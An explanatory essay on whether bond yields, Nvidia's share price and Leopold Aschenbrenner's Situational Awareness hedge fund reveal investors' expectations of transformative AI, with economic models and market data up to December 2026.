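An individual could make the bet by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back after the price fell. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund of inflation-linked bonds with an average maturity of about 20 years would lose 60% of its value if yields rose by three points. That figure is too high, because each further rise in yields takes a percentage of an already lower price. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 45%. They named one person who had publicly made such a bet. The AI safety researcher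 Paul Christiano had written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

### Had bond traders heard the argument?

A commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay objected that prices can only reflect what traders have thought about. A company's share price reflects its prospects because analysts write reports about its products and managers. The commenter believed that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no estimates of AI timelines and their effect on interest rates. If so, low rates were not evidence about AI.

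Other commenters found this hard to believe. The arguments were public, AI had been in the news all year, and anyone who noticed a mistake this large could get rich from it. One wrote that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. Another answered that nobody there would make a multi-year bet on interest rates with the firm's money, because Jane Street doesn't make that kind of trade. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and find someone willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars. On this account, people on Wall Street had heard the argument, but their job was to trade other things.

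How much this matters depends on whose view sets the bond price. When Benzell and Fradkin asked Halperin, he first said it was the view of the marginal trader, who would tend to be the best informed. If so, a few well-funded experts would be enough to set the price, and low rates would mean that those experts disagreed with short timelines. When they pressed him further, he gave the essay's answer, an average of views weighted by wealth and perhaps adjusted for willingness to take risks.

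If interest rates reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs, an idea has to spread widely before it noticeably affects them. Suppose that investors with 1% of all wealth think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, while everyone else ignores the possibility. Based on the table above, this would raise the 30-year real rate by about 1% of 6.5 percentage points, or 7 basis points. By comparison, the rate moved by 200 basis points in 2022 for unrelated reasons. The believers would have to own about 15% of all wealth to raise the rate by one percentage point.

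The argument quickly found readers outside the effective altruism movement. The economist Tyler Cowen shared it on his blog that January, in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), and called its three authors "all favorite thinkers of mine". He raised no objection there, although his "third law" holds that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Benzell, also an economist, commented under Cowen's post that the essay was "so dumb". He had been studying AI that automates perhaps 60% of jobs, a scenario in which interest rates could easily stay low. He changed his mind when Halperin explained that the essay was only about growth of 30% a year or extinction. If a specialist could misread the argument this badly, bond traders who came across it may have misunderstood it too.

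Fradkin was still not persuaded, because he thought that by the time enough investors expected 30% growth to move interest rates, the signs would be obvious in other economic statistics and people would learn nothing new from rates. Halperin replied that rates depend on expected growth, while wages and output would change only once the technology existed. Fradkin's objection is a prediction about how belief in transformative AI will spread. If investors believe in it only after seeing its effects, bond yields will give little warning, even if the formula works well.

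### What use is a winning bet?

Even a trader who knows and believes the argument may have no reason to act on it, because the profits may arrive when money is useless. Kokotajlo faced this problem in 2020. Suppose that rates will rise only on the last day before transformative AI. Nobody would want to own the winning bet on that day, so nobody would pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. The bet is worth making only if the idea spreads fast enough for other investors to come to agree in time.

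Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that anyone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will take over practically overnight and that markets will not notice in advance. This is a fair reply to someone who expects a gradual transition, but it is weaker against someone who expects most investors to stay sceptical until the last year or two, and that expectation doesn't seem especially strange.

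They also pointed out that people can profit without waiting for the market to agree, by borrowing money and spending it now. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year, and the real interest rate is zero. Borrowing $10 then costs them $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance they will never repay it. The loan remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. Yudkowsky's $100 from Caplan was such a loan, and Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists could borrow in the same way to pay for AI safety research.

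This is a sound reason for any one person to borrow, but it has little effect on interest rates, because lenders limit what people can borrow and even a billionaire can only consume so much. Spending would move real rates noticeably only if many millions of ordinary savers put less into their pensions. If informed traders stay out of the market for the reason above, the 30-year rate reflects those savers' beliefs, and few of them had heard of AI timelines in 2023.

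### Would bonds reveal the belief?

Several economists doubt that real rates would rise even if everyone had heard the argument and accepted it. They question whether bond yields can reveal a belief in explosive growth. Their objections mostly do not affect the extinction half of the argument, because people could not use their savings after extinction, whatever new products existed and however wealth was distributed.

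The formula assumes that an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. The economist Philip Trammell showed that new products can prevent this, however rich people become. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy 50 more years of healthy life in 2040 has a strong reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that if new products always make up for rising wealth, the prospect of AI-driven growth would leave the real rate unchanged. In the worked example, people consume about four times as much with the boom as without it, so new products would have to make each dollar about four times as useful as it would otherwise be. A cure for ageing might do that, but better televisions probably would not.

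Nicholas Decker, an economics writer, went further in a passage that Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He argued that growth includes both more goods and better goods. If AI makes everything better while prices stay the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment in the future than it does today, so people would want to save more and interest rates would fall.

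This doesn't follow under logarithmic utility. If the quality of everything doubles, people gain the same amount of satisfaction whether they spend a little or a lot, so the value of an extra dollar doesn't change, and neither do rates. Rates would fall only if people were less averse to unequal consumption than logarithmic utility implies, or if AI produced new kinds of goods, as Trammell argues. Decker's point still weakens the case for inferring AI timelines from bond yields, because growth that consists of better goods at the same prices might not affect yields.

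Chow and colleagues mention another exception. If people care only about their consumption relative to other people's, growth that lifts everybody equally won't make them feel richer, so they won't save less. They think people also care about their absolute consumption, in which case rates would still rise, but by less.

### Two models of who gets rich

The formula treats the population as a single person who receives the average income. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers that reach opposite conclusions about what happens when AI makes some people much richer than others. The debate had spread beyond the forum where it began by the time Blockworks, which writes mainly for cryptocurrency investors, contrasted the two papers in a newsletter.

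*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing to build wealth before transformative AI arrives. In the model, the AI takes over all human work, and the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls it. Each household's share of that income depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more AI labour. Households therefore save as much as they can beforehand. Because they all do this, none gains a larger share by spending less.

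Interest rates rise in this model, even though more saving would normally lower them. This is because only capital such as machinery and buildings, not bonds, counts towards a household's share, so lenders want a high interest rate in return for giving up a claim on the future. The one-year rate is 9.85% with Cotra's timeline and 16.34% with one from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Both would be about 3% without the race for wealth. The 30-year rate rises to more than 12% with either timeline, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% without the race.

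If Maresca's first model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI. But the model has some implausible features. Households begin by saving around 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on the rule that bonds don't count. If they did, a lender would give up nothing by holding one, and the extra saving would tend to push interest rates down.

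The second paper has the opposite result. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

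Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI moves wealth towards households that own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds then expect to consume less, so they save more, even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. To adapt the worked example, suppose that the typical bond buyer is a worker who sees a one-in-five chance that AI will halve his or her consumption from year five, compared with what it would otherwise have been. The ten-year real yield is then 1.2%, compared with the 3.0% that the same worker would accept without AI. The same arithmetic applies if people expect AI to cause a terrible disaster short of extinction, because they have a strong reason to save for it.

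Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in the essay. They argued that prices follow wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its wish to spend now will dominate the bond market. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first argument assumes that the future rich can borrow against their gains or own bonds they can sell. If they hold mostly shares and can't easily borrow more, people worried about their jobs will set the bond price. Chow and colleagues come close to conceding this in the paper. In economies where people cannot insure themselves against losing income, the formula has an extra term that lowers the rate, and its size depends on the risks facing whoever most wants to save. Growth still raises the rate if that term stays the same, but AI that threatens wages while raising growth would change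 the term too.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of major AI models. They list two further ways good news about AI could lower yields. The gains may go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive and want to hold it in safe assets. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

Interest rates can also rise without anyone expecting explosive growth. Halperin told Beckworth that technology companies were borrowing enormous sums for data centres, including about $27 billion through a recent Meta bond issue, and that this was probably already pushing up rates. A company may borrow for a data centre because it expects healthy profits over the next five years, without any view on whether the economy will ever grow by 30%.

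Halperin conceded in the same conversation that growth of 5% a year would be "astounding" but hard to detect in interest rates. He was confident that growth above 10% would raise them a lot. In Maresca's second model, growth is 11% and the safe interest rate is near zero, which is a direct counterexample if the model's assumptions about who owns what are realistic.

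## Nvidia's share price and analysts' forecasts since 2023

Bond yields may not reveal what investors believe about AI, so an obvious alternative is the share price of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models. Nvidia also provides an unusually good record of when investors were surprised, and by how much. Every three months it reports its revenue and forecasts the next quarter's (its "guidance"). Analysts at banks and research firms publish their own forecasts beforehand, so anyone can compare Nvidia's figures with the analysts' and see how the share price responded.

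### The guidance of May 2023

Nvidia published its results for February to April 2023 on the evening of 24 May, almost six months after the release of ChatGPT. Revenue was $7.19 billion, and analysts had expected $6.52 billion (Ebrahim, 2023). Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11.00 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%. Analysts had expected $7.2 billion (Fortune, 2023), so Nvidia's forecast was 53% higher. The shares had been trading at around $305, and early the next day they were up 25%.

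Nvidia's shares rose 25% from Wednesday to Thursday because investors had not expected guidance of $11 billion. The shares had already roughly doubled since January, so the price reflected part of this information before the announcement. Investors knew that AI would help Nvidia, but they had badly underestimated how much.

Judging by the size of the jump, investors must also have expected demand to stay higher for years, not just for one quarter. *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise* (Gordon, 2023) reports that the company's market value passed $900 billion, which means it gained at least $180 billion overnight. The extra sales in the forecast came to only $3.8 billion.

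None of this contradicts the weaker version of the efficient market hypothesis, in which prices reflect only public information, because Nvidia's managers could see incoming orders that were not yet visible to investors. EntreMed's shares, by contrast, jumped on a result that had been published five months earlier. Nvidia's guidance also gives no information about AI timelines. Higher chip sales show that customers want chips, but they might want them for chatbots that never add a percentage point to economic growth.

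### Did the forecasts improve?

Analysts raised their forecasts immediately, but by far too little. Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance*, written the day after the jump, raised its forecast for growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which comes mostly from AI chips, from 19% to 30% a year over the next five years. That revenue had just reached $4.28 billion a quarter. At 30% a year, it would have reached about $10.7 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It actually reached $107.6 billion, ten times as much, which means it grew by about 150% a year.

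Morningstar also raised its estimate of a share's value from $200 to $300, well below the new share price of $386. Investors were more optimistic than Morningstar, but they still underestimated Nvidia. Nvidia has since split each share into ten, so $386 in 2023 corresponds to $38.60 today. Someone who missed the jump and bought at that price would have had about 3.6 times as much money in early December 2026, even after the shares fell a long way that autumn. Hindsight exaggerates the mistake, because an investor in 2023 could not have been sure that Nvidia would win.

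The share price has reacted less and less to new guidance, even though the numbers have become enormous:

| Date of report | Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter | First move in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $11 billion | +25% |
| May 2024 | $28 billion | +4% |
| November 2026 | $130 billion | +2.3% |

*Nvidia shares jump 4% as the AI boom fuels another blockbuster quarter* (King, 2024) reported that the May 2024 forecast also beat analysts' expectations. By then, though, investors expected good news from Nvidia, and the share price already reflected much of it.

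On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. Analysts had expected revenue of $109.15 billion, according to *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026). Their forecast was 6% too low, compared with 10% too low for the quarter reported in May 2023, but the error in dollars had grown from $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion.

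The forecasts have improved partly because analysts copy Nvidia's own guidance. Nvidia had told investors to expect revenue of about $108 billion, and the analysts' figure was only 1% higher. Investors seem to have learned that Nvidia tends to beat its guidance, which would explain why a 6% surprise in revenue moved the shares so little. Before the report, option prices had implied a move of 7 to 8.5% in either direction, so traders had prepared for a larger move than the one that followed.

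Forecasts for the next three months have therefore become more accurate, but this is little evidence that forecasts for the next three years have too. For example, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that technology companies' capital spending on AI, which pays for data centres and chips, will grow by 16% a year, from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. By comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026, and its total revenue grew by 42% in the last six months of that period.

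Like Morningstar in 2023, Goldman Sachs expects growth to slow sharply. Goldman may be right, because Nvidia's data-centre business now sells equipment at a rate of about $430 billion a year, and its customers cannot double that spending many more times. But an investor who relied on similar forecasts in 2023 would have missed most of the boom.

### What growth does the share price require?

A share is worth the profits its owner can expect to receive, with later profits counting for less. If a company earns E next year, its profits grow at a rate g for ever, and investors demand a return of r, the price is

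E/(1 + r) + E(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + E(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = E/(r − g)

Turning this round gives g = r − E/price, the growth rate that makes a given price fair.

Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A price reported during trading in National Business Daily's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) implies that they closed at about $139. Nvidia had earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter, equivalent to $10.80 a year, so buyers were paying about 13 times a year's profit, which makes E/price 7.8%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.0%, and investors usually want several points more for the risk of owning shares, so suppose r, the return they require, is 10%.

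The required growth rate is 10 − 7.8 = 2.2% a year, which is slower than the US economy normally grows before adjusting for inflation. The calculation assumes that shareholders eventually receive every dollar of profit. In the latest quarter, Nvidia paid out $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion profit through dividends and share buybacks. If shareholders never benefited from the rest, profits would have to grow by 6.7% a year.

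Profits will not grow at a constant rate for ever, so the table compares the price with a few other profit paths. It keeps r at 10% and again assumes that all profits reach shareholders.

| What happens to Nvidia's profits | Fair price, as a multiple of a year's profit |
|---|---|
| Fall by 36% at once, then grow by 5% a year | 13 |
| Grow by 5% a year | 20 |
| Double in three years, then grow by 5% a year | 33 |
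| Grow by 30% a year for ten years, then by 5% | 128 |

The actual price matches the first row. Investors were paying for Nvidia as if it were about to lose more than a third of its profits and then become an ordinary company. They could also have been demanding a much higher return because they thought the profits were risky. If they demanded 15%, growth of 7.2% a year would justify the price, still far below the rate Nvidia had been achieving.

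Nvidia's shares had not been this cheap relative to the previous four quarters' profits since at least 2014, according to *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026). The company expected revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, according to *Nvidia's Fiscal 2028 Earnings Multiple Drops to About 9.2 Times* (EconoTimes, 2026). In September, the analyst Gil Luria had said of Nvidia's results, "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue" (interview in Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

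Nvidia also gave investors a new reason to doubt its reported profits on 4 December, when it delayed its quarterly filing and admitted to weaknesses in its financial controls (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). If the true profits are lower, justifying the share price would take more growth than the reported profits suggest.

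The third row is more relevant to earlier years, because EconoTimes put Nvidia's average multiple over the past five years at about 35. A buyer at that price needed profits to double in about three years and then grow only as fast as an ordinary economy. That is a very good outcome for one company, but many industries have had similar booms, and a buyer could expect it without believing that the world economy would grow by 30% a year. A buyer who did expect 30% growth, and who thought Nvidia would keep pace with it while investors still demanded a 10% return, should have been willing to pay almost four times as much.

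Goldman Sachs' forecast for capital spending, which totals about $6.1 trillion from 2027 to 2031, also describes a boom in one industry. If the equipment lasts five years and its owners want a 10% return, AI would have to earn them about $1.6 trillion a year by 2032, after running costs. That is a little over 1% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Growth of 30% would add $36 trillion in a single year. Companies could therefore spend these sums, fully confident of earning them back, without expecting anything close to transformative AI.

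### Why a high price would prove little

It is hard to tell from Nvidia's share price whether investors expect transformative AI. If the shares rose to 100 times the company's profits, investors might expect transformative AI, or they might just expect an exceptionally long boom in chips. A low price would be just as hard to interpret, because someone can expect transformative AI and still not want to own Nvidia.

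Events in September 2026 show how little one can learn from whether Nvidia's shares rise or fall. On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When markets reopened on Tuesday, Nvidia fell by 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. Two possible explanations have nothing to do with how soon transformative AI will arrive. Investors may have ignored Huang, who profits when people believe in AI. Luria's explanation was that traders treat Nvidia as a source of cash, selling its shares to buy those of companies like CoreWeave.

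Much of the profit may also go to companies whose shares investors cannot buy. When Huang made his announcement, the two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both private, so ordinary investors had no direct way to bet on one against the other. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, while OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). On 4 December, Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% while OpenAI's disappointing revenue pulled down most of the industry, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*.

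Competition could pass the benefits of AI on to customers and leave little for shareholders. Halperin told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like the taxi companies Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. Nvidia is at least as exposed to this risk, because it keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to make its products. If cheaper rivals pushed that down to 50 cents, its operating profit would fall by 37% even if its sales stayed the same, which is almost exactly the fall in the first row of the table. The price in December 2026 is therefore compatible with AI doing extremely well and Nvidia's customers getting most of the money.

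Governments may take some of the profits too, through taxes or by nationalising the companies. They can also block sales, and Nvidia's latest guidance assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Some developers have volunteered to give money away. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Halperin mentioned OpenAI's original promise to return profits above $100 billion to humanity, although the company was already moving to change it by then. An investor who expected OpenAI to build transformative AI under that rule would not have valued the company at the trillions of dollars the technology might earn.

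A yearly risk of extinction raises the return that shareholders require, as it does for lenders, and so lowers the share price. If investors expected Nvidia's profits to grow by 5% a year, adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction would reduce the fair multiple from 20 to 12.5, which is also close to the actual multiple. An observer cannot tell from the multiple alone whether investors fear cheaper chips or extinction, although cheaper chips are clearly the more likely explanation.

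Higher interest rates are the least intuitive reason. In the last table, investors demanded 10% however fast profits grew. But if AI makes the whole economy grow faster, real interest rates should rise, and r rises with them. Leaving out uncertainty and extinction, the formula for interest rates gives a real rate of impatience plus γ times growth, where γ is aversion to unequal consumption. Assume impatience of 1%, add five points for the risk of shares, and take a company whose profits grow exactly as fast as the economy. After inflation, its fair multiple is

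1/(r − g) = 1/(0.01 + 0.05 + γg − g)

With γ = 1, the multiple is 16.7 whether the economy grows by 2% a year or by 30%, because investors discount the larger profits at a correspondingly higher rate. With γ = 2, the multiple drops from 12.5 at 2% growth to 2.8 at 30%. Faster growth makes the average company more valuable only if γ is below 1.

Economists disagree about which of these cases is realistic. Halperin said on the podcast that macroeconomists usually put γ above 1 and financial economists usually put it below 1. His own estimates with Chow and Mazlish suggest that it is above 1, in which case news of explosive growth would lower the average share price. Nvidia's shares could still rise if its profits grew much faster than the economy. But its share price would then depend on how large the gains are, when they come and how much of them Nvidia captures, and an observer cannot tell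 from the price how much each contributes.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might even pay a high price for AI shares because they expect AI to make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model of this idea. AI generated the whole paper except for a preface by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve. He wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents then wrote and revised the text, proofs and code until he was satisfied.

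In the paper's model, a sudden advance in AI, or "singularity", raises total consumption by 50%. The typical investor's share of consumption halves because most of the gains go to founders and early backers, whose stakes the public cannot buy. The investor therefore consumes 25% less than before. The model assumes strong risk aversion (γ = 4), so an extra dollar becomes (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2, times as valuable to the investor.

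Shares in listed AI companies pay out most in this situation. Their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. The shares work like fire insurance, which people buy at an expected loss because it pays when they need the money most. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. That chance is roughly the FTX Future Fund's 20% chance of AGI by 2043 spread evenly over the years, so the effect doesn't depend on short timelines. A higher chance of extinction reduces the premium, because the dividends only help investors who survive.

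The singularity in this model is a single jump, after which growth returns to 2% a year, so it is milder than transformative AI. Chen also notes that the agents overlooked relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and that one of the paper's three main propositions is wrong as written because of a mistake in his outline. That proposition concerns whether households would want to block AI development, so the mistake doesn't affect the result about share prices.

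The harder problem is that the explanation fits the middle of 2026 better than the end. The paper, dated July, starts from the "extraordinary valuations" of AI shares, but by late November Nvidia was cheaper relative to its profits than Microsoft. Investors may still have been buying Nvidia as insurance while expecting its profits to fall, but the price doesn't show this. The model also implies that the premium should shrink as the public becomes able to buy shares in more of the AI industry, since investors could then insure themselves directly. Anthropic's listing is a small test of this, although the effect would be very hard to detect amid so much other news about Nvidia.

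## The Situational Awareness essay and hedge fund

Bond yields and share prices are only indirect evidence of investors' beliefs about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is easier to interpret, because he published his beliefs before he started it. He named the fund Situational Awareness, after his June 2024 essay. Hedge funds invest for wealthy clients and institutions, and can borrow money to buy more shares or bet that shares will fall. Aschenbrenner's fund peaked at about $45 billion of assets in July 2026, and lost two thirds of its value that month.

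Aschenbrenner came from the community where the arguments about transformative AI first spread, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed their interest-rate argument partly through debates with him. He began his career at the FTX Future Fund, then worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in 2024.

### What the essay claimed

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence, AI smarter than any human, by the end of the decade. He extrapolated from growth in the computing power behind the best models, about 3.2-fold a year, and from better algorithms, which made each unit of computing about 3.2 times as useful each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power tenfold each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He expected a further gain from turning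 chatbots into agents that can work on their own.

He wrote that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that the trends implied another jump of that size by 2027. This is the loosest step in his argument, because the trends are in computing and the school ages are only an analogy. After that, he argued, hundreds of millions of AGIs could do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in a year or less. He thought economic growth of 30% a year or more could follow, so his forecast was about transformative AI in the full sense.

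On the Dwarkesh Podcast the day the essay came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AI "an industrial process" because each new model needs a larger cluster of chips and more power plants. He estimated that a single cluster in about 2030 could cost over $1 trillion and use about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

Aschenbrenner also guessed in the essay that only a few hundred people understood what was coming, mainly employees of AI developers and others in San Francisco, while Nvidia analysts still thought 2024 might be close to the peak. He drew on public information, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, by the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025), quoted an expert who said the ideas were already common wisdom. Both claims could be right if the ideas were common knowledge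 in a few laboratories but few fund managers had heard them.

He expected bond traders to catch on eventually, pushing interest rates up. *Situational Awareness Two Years On* (2026) calls this his "big bond short", a bet on real rates above 10%, and notes that it had not paid off by May 2026. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% that March.

His forecasts about the industry did better. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner named electricity as the main constraint on AI about six months before the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its best-known figures on the subject. Gas turbine manufacturers later sold out through 2027. His remark about Nvidia also looks good now, although *Retrospective Book Review* points out that it would have looked less impressive for up to a year after he wrote it.

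### The fund's money and returns

The first large backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Aschenbrenner's website (kiankyars, 2026). They already knew the AI industry well, so their investment is weak evidence that the idea had reached Wall Street.

Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund began in November 2024 with a little over $100 million (Xiaojing, Tencent, 2026, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*), but the newsletter *The 25 year old taking on Wall St* puts the starting sum at $225 million. The fund returned 47% in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 6%. The newsletter incorrectly reports that the fund beat the index by 47% in its first six months.

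Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists the later returns up to June 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the loss that followed:

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $196 |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $305 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,644 |
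| July–September 2026 | −65% | $575 |

The last two rows combine to a gain of 88.5% for the first nine months of 2026, the figure Aschenbrenner gave his investors. The fund was volatile from the start. Prajan reports a gain of 67% for the second quarter of 2025, so the fund must have lost about 12% in the first quarter.

Few clients earned these returns on most of their money. The fund managed about $1.5 billion in October 2025, more than $4 billion in early 2026 and nearly $40 billion at the end of June. A 439% gain turns $4 billion into about $22 billion, so if none of these figures includes borrowed money, roughly $18 billion came from new clients. If they had all joined just before July, they would have lost almost $12 billion by September, while the older clients' $4 billion gained $3.5 billion over the year. The fund could therefore be up 88.5% for the year even though its clients as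 a group had lost money, much as ARK's clients had.

### What the filings showed

American investment managers with more than $100 million of US-listed shares must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, on a form called a 13F. The form covers US-listed shares and the options a manager has bought. It leaves out private companies, most shares listed abroad, cash, loans and short sales (selling borrowed shares to bet that their price will fall). It also leaves out government bonds, so these filings cannot show whether Aschenbrenner ever made the bet against bonds that his argument implies.

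| Date of holdings | Total in the 13F | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion | Bloom Energy (the largest), CoreWeave, Cipher Mining |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of put options on chip companies, more bitcoin miners |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion | Nine positions |

In *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, Sharon Goldman (2026) described how the fund's holdings at the end of 2025 followed closely from the essay's claim about electricity. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that can power a data centre without a connection to the grid. Bitcoin miners such as Cipher Mining already have large grid connections, which they can use to power AI chips instead.

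The fund's filing for March 2026 seemed to show a sudden change of mind. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, so it gains value when the share falls. InsiderSet's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* lists only one put at the end of December. Three months later, the fund held puts on nearly every major AI chip company, with a face value of $8.46 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). In *Ex-OpenAI's Aschenbrenner Bet $5.5B on AI Chips*, Beliūnas (2026) divided that figure by the filing's total of $13.68 billion and called the fund "62% short semiconductors".

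That figure greatly overstates the bet, because managers must report an option at the value of the shares it covers, whatever they paid for it. For example, a filing would list puts on a million shares trading at $100 as $100 million. If the right to sell at $100 for the next six months costs $8 a share, the fund has paid $8 million and cannot lose more than that. If the share price falls to $80, the fund makes $12 million, which is the $20 million the puts are then worth minus the $8 million it paid.

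At that price, puts with a face value of $8.46 billion would have cost about $680 million. If they paid out only after a large fall, they might have cost 2% of face value, or $170 million. Without the puts, the total was $5.2 billion, slightly less than in December, so the reported doubling of the portfolio came entirely from the way the form counts options.

Aschenbrenner's puts may have been a hedge against losses on chipmakers he owned, rather than a bet against the industry. One of his most successful investments was SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, which does not appear in the filings because its shares trade in Seoul. By July he was betting against Micron, an American memory company, to protect himself against a fall in SK Hynix. If the puts served the same purpose, an investor who copied only them would have bet against chipmakers while Aschenbrenner was betting on them.

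The later filings misled people too. *Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026) reported in November that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. That figure matches the fall in the fund's 13F total, but most of that fall came from selling shares, and the fund's clients were up for the year.

### The collapse of July 2026

Aschenbrenner told investors that for every $100 of clients' money, the fund owned about $160 of shares and bet against about $100 of others. At those levels, it would lose $48 if the shares it owned fell by 30% and another $19 if the shares it bet against rose by 19%, which together would equal July's loss of 67%. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) put the fund's leverage higher, at three to four times its clients' money.

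The fund's bets against other shares, which were supposed to protect it when the market fell, made its July loss worse. Micron fell much less than SK Hynix and the Japanese memory company Kioxia, while the software and outsourcing companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to ruin rose by 30 to 50%. Rumours that the fund was in trouble brought more selling, and Roytburg reported that rivals were betting against the shares it owned.

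The fund's lenders then demanded more collateral for their loans (margin calls). The fund sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount within 36 hours, according to Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). About a day later, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged and the same shares rose by 15 to 29%. A 20% rise on $16 billion is worth $3.2 billion.

This is close to what Shleifer and Vishny described, except that lenders, not clients, forced the sale. Shares in several AI companies fell partly because one of their most committed owners had borrowed too much, and an observer who took the fall as news about AI would have been wrong. But limits to arbitrage explain the loss only if the shares were underpriced, and one day's rebound is poor evidence of that.

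Press reports often give the fund's loss as $35 billion. CNBC's Hugh Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. Clients probably lost less, since a 67% loss on $40 billion is about $27 billion. The other $8 billion or so may be loans that the fund repaid.

By the end of September the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The published returns end that month, just before AI shares fell sharply again, so the fund has presumably lost more since. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing and suspended bets against shares, which would make the fund much harder to wipe out. He is also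 taking no new money for now. About 70% of the fund is in listed shares. If those had fallen by a quarter and everything else had kept its value, the fund would still be up about 55% for the year.

### Information, borrowing or luck?

Aschenbrenner bought SK Hynix at about $123 a share, and the price later reached about $1,990. An investor who put everything into the stock then, without borrowing, would have had about 16 times as much money at the peak. The fund's clients also had about 16 times as much by June 2026 as in January 2025, so it's impossible to tell from the return alone how much came from choosing well and how much from borrowing.

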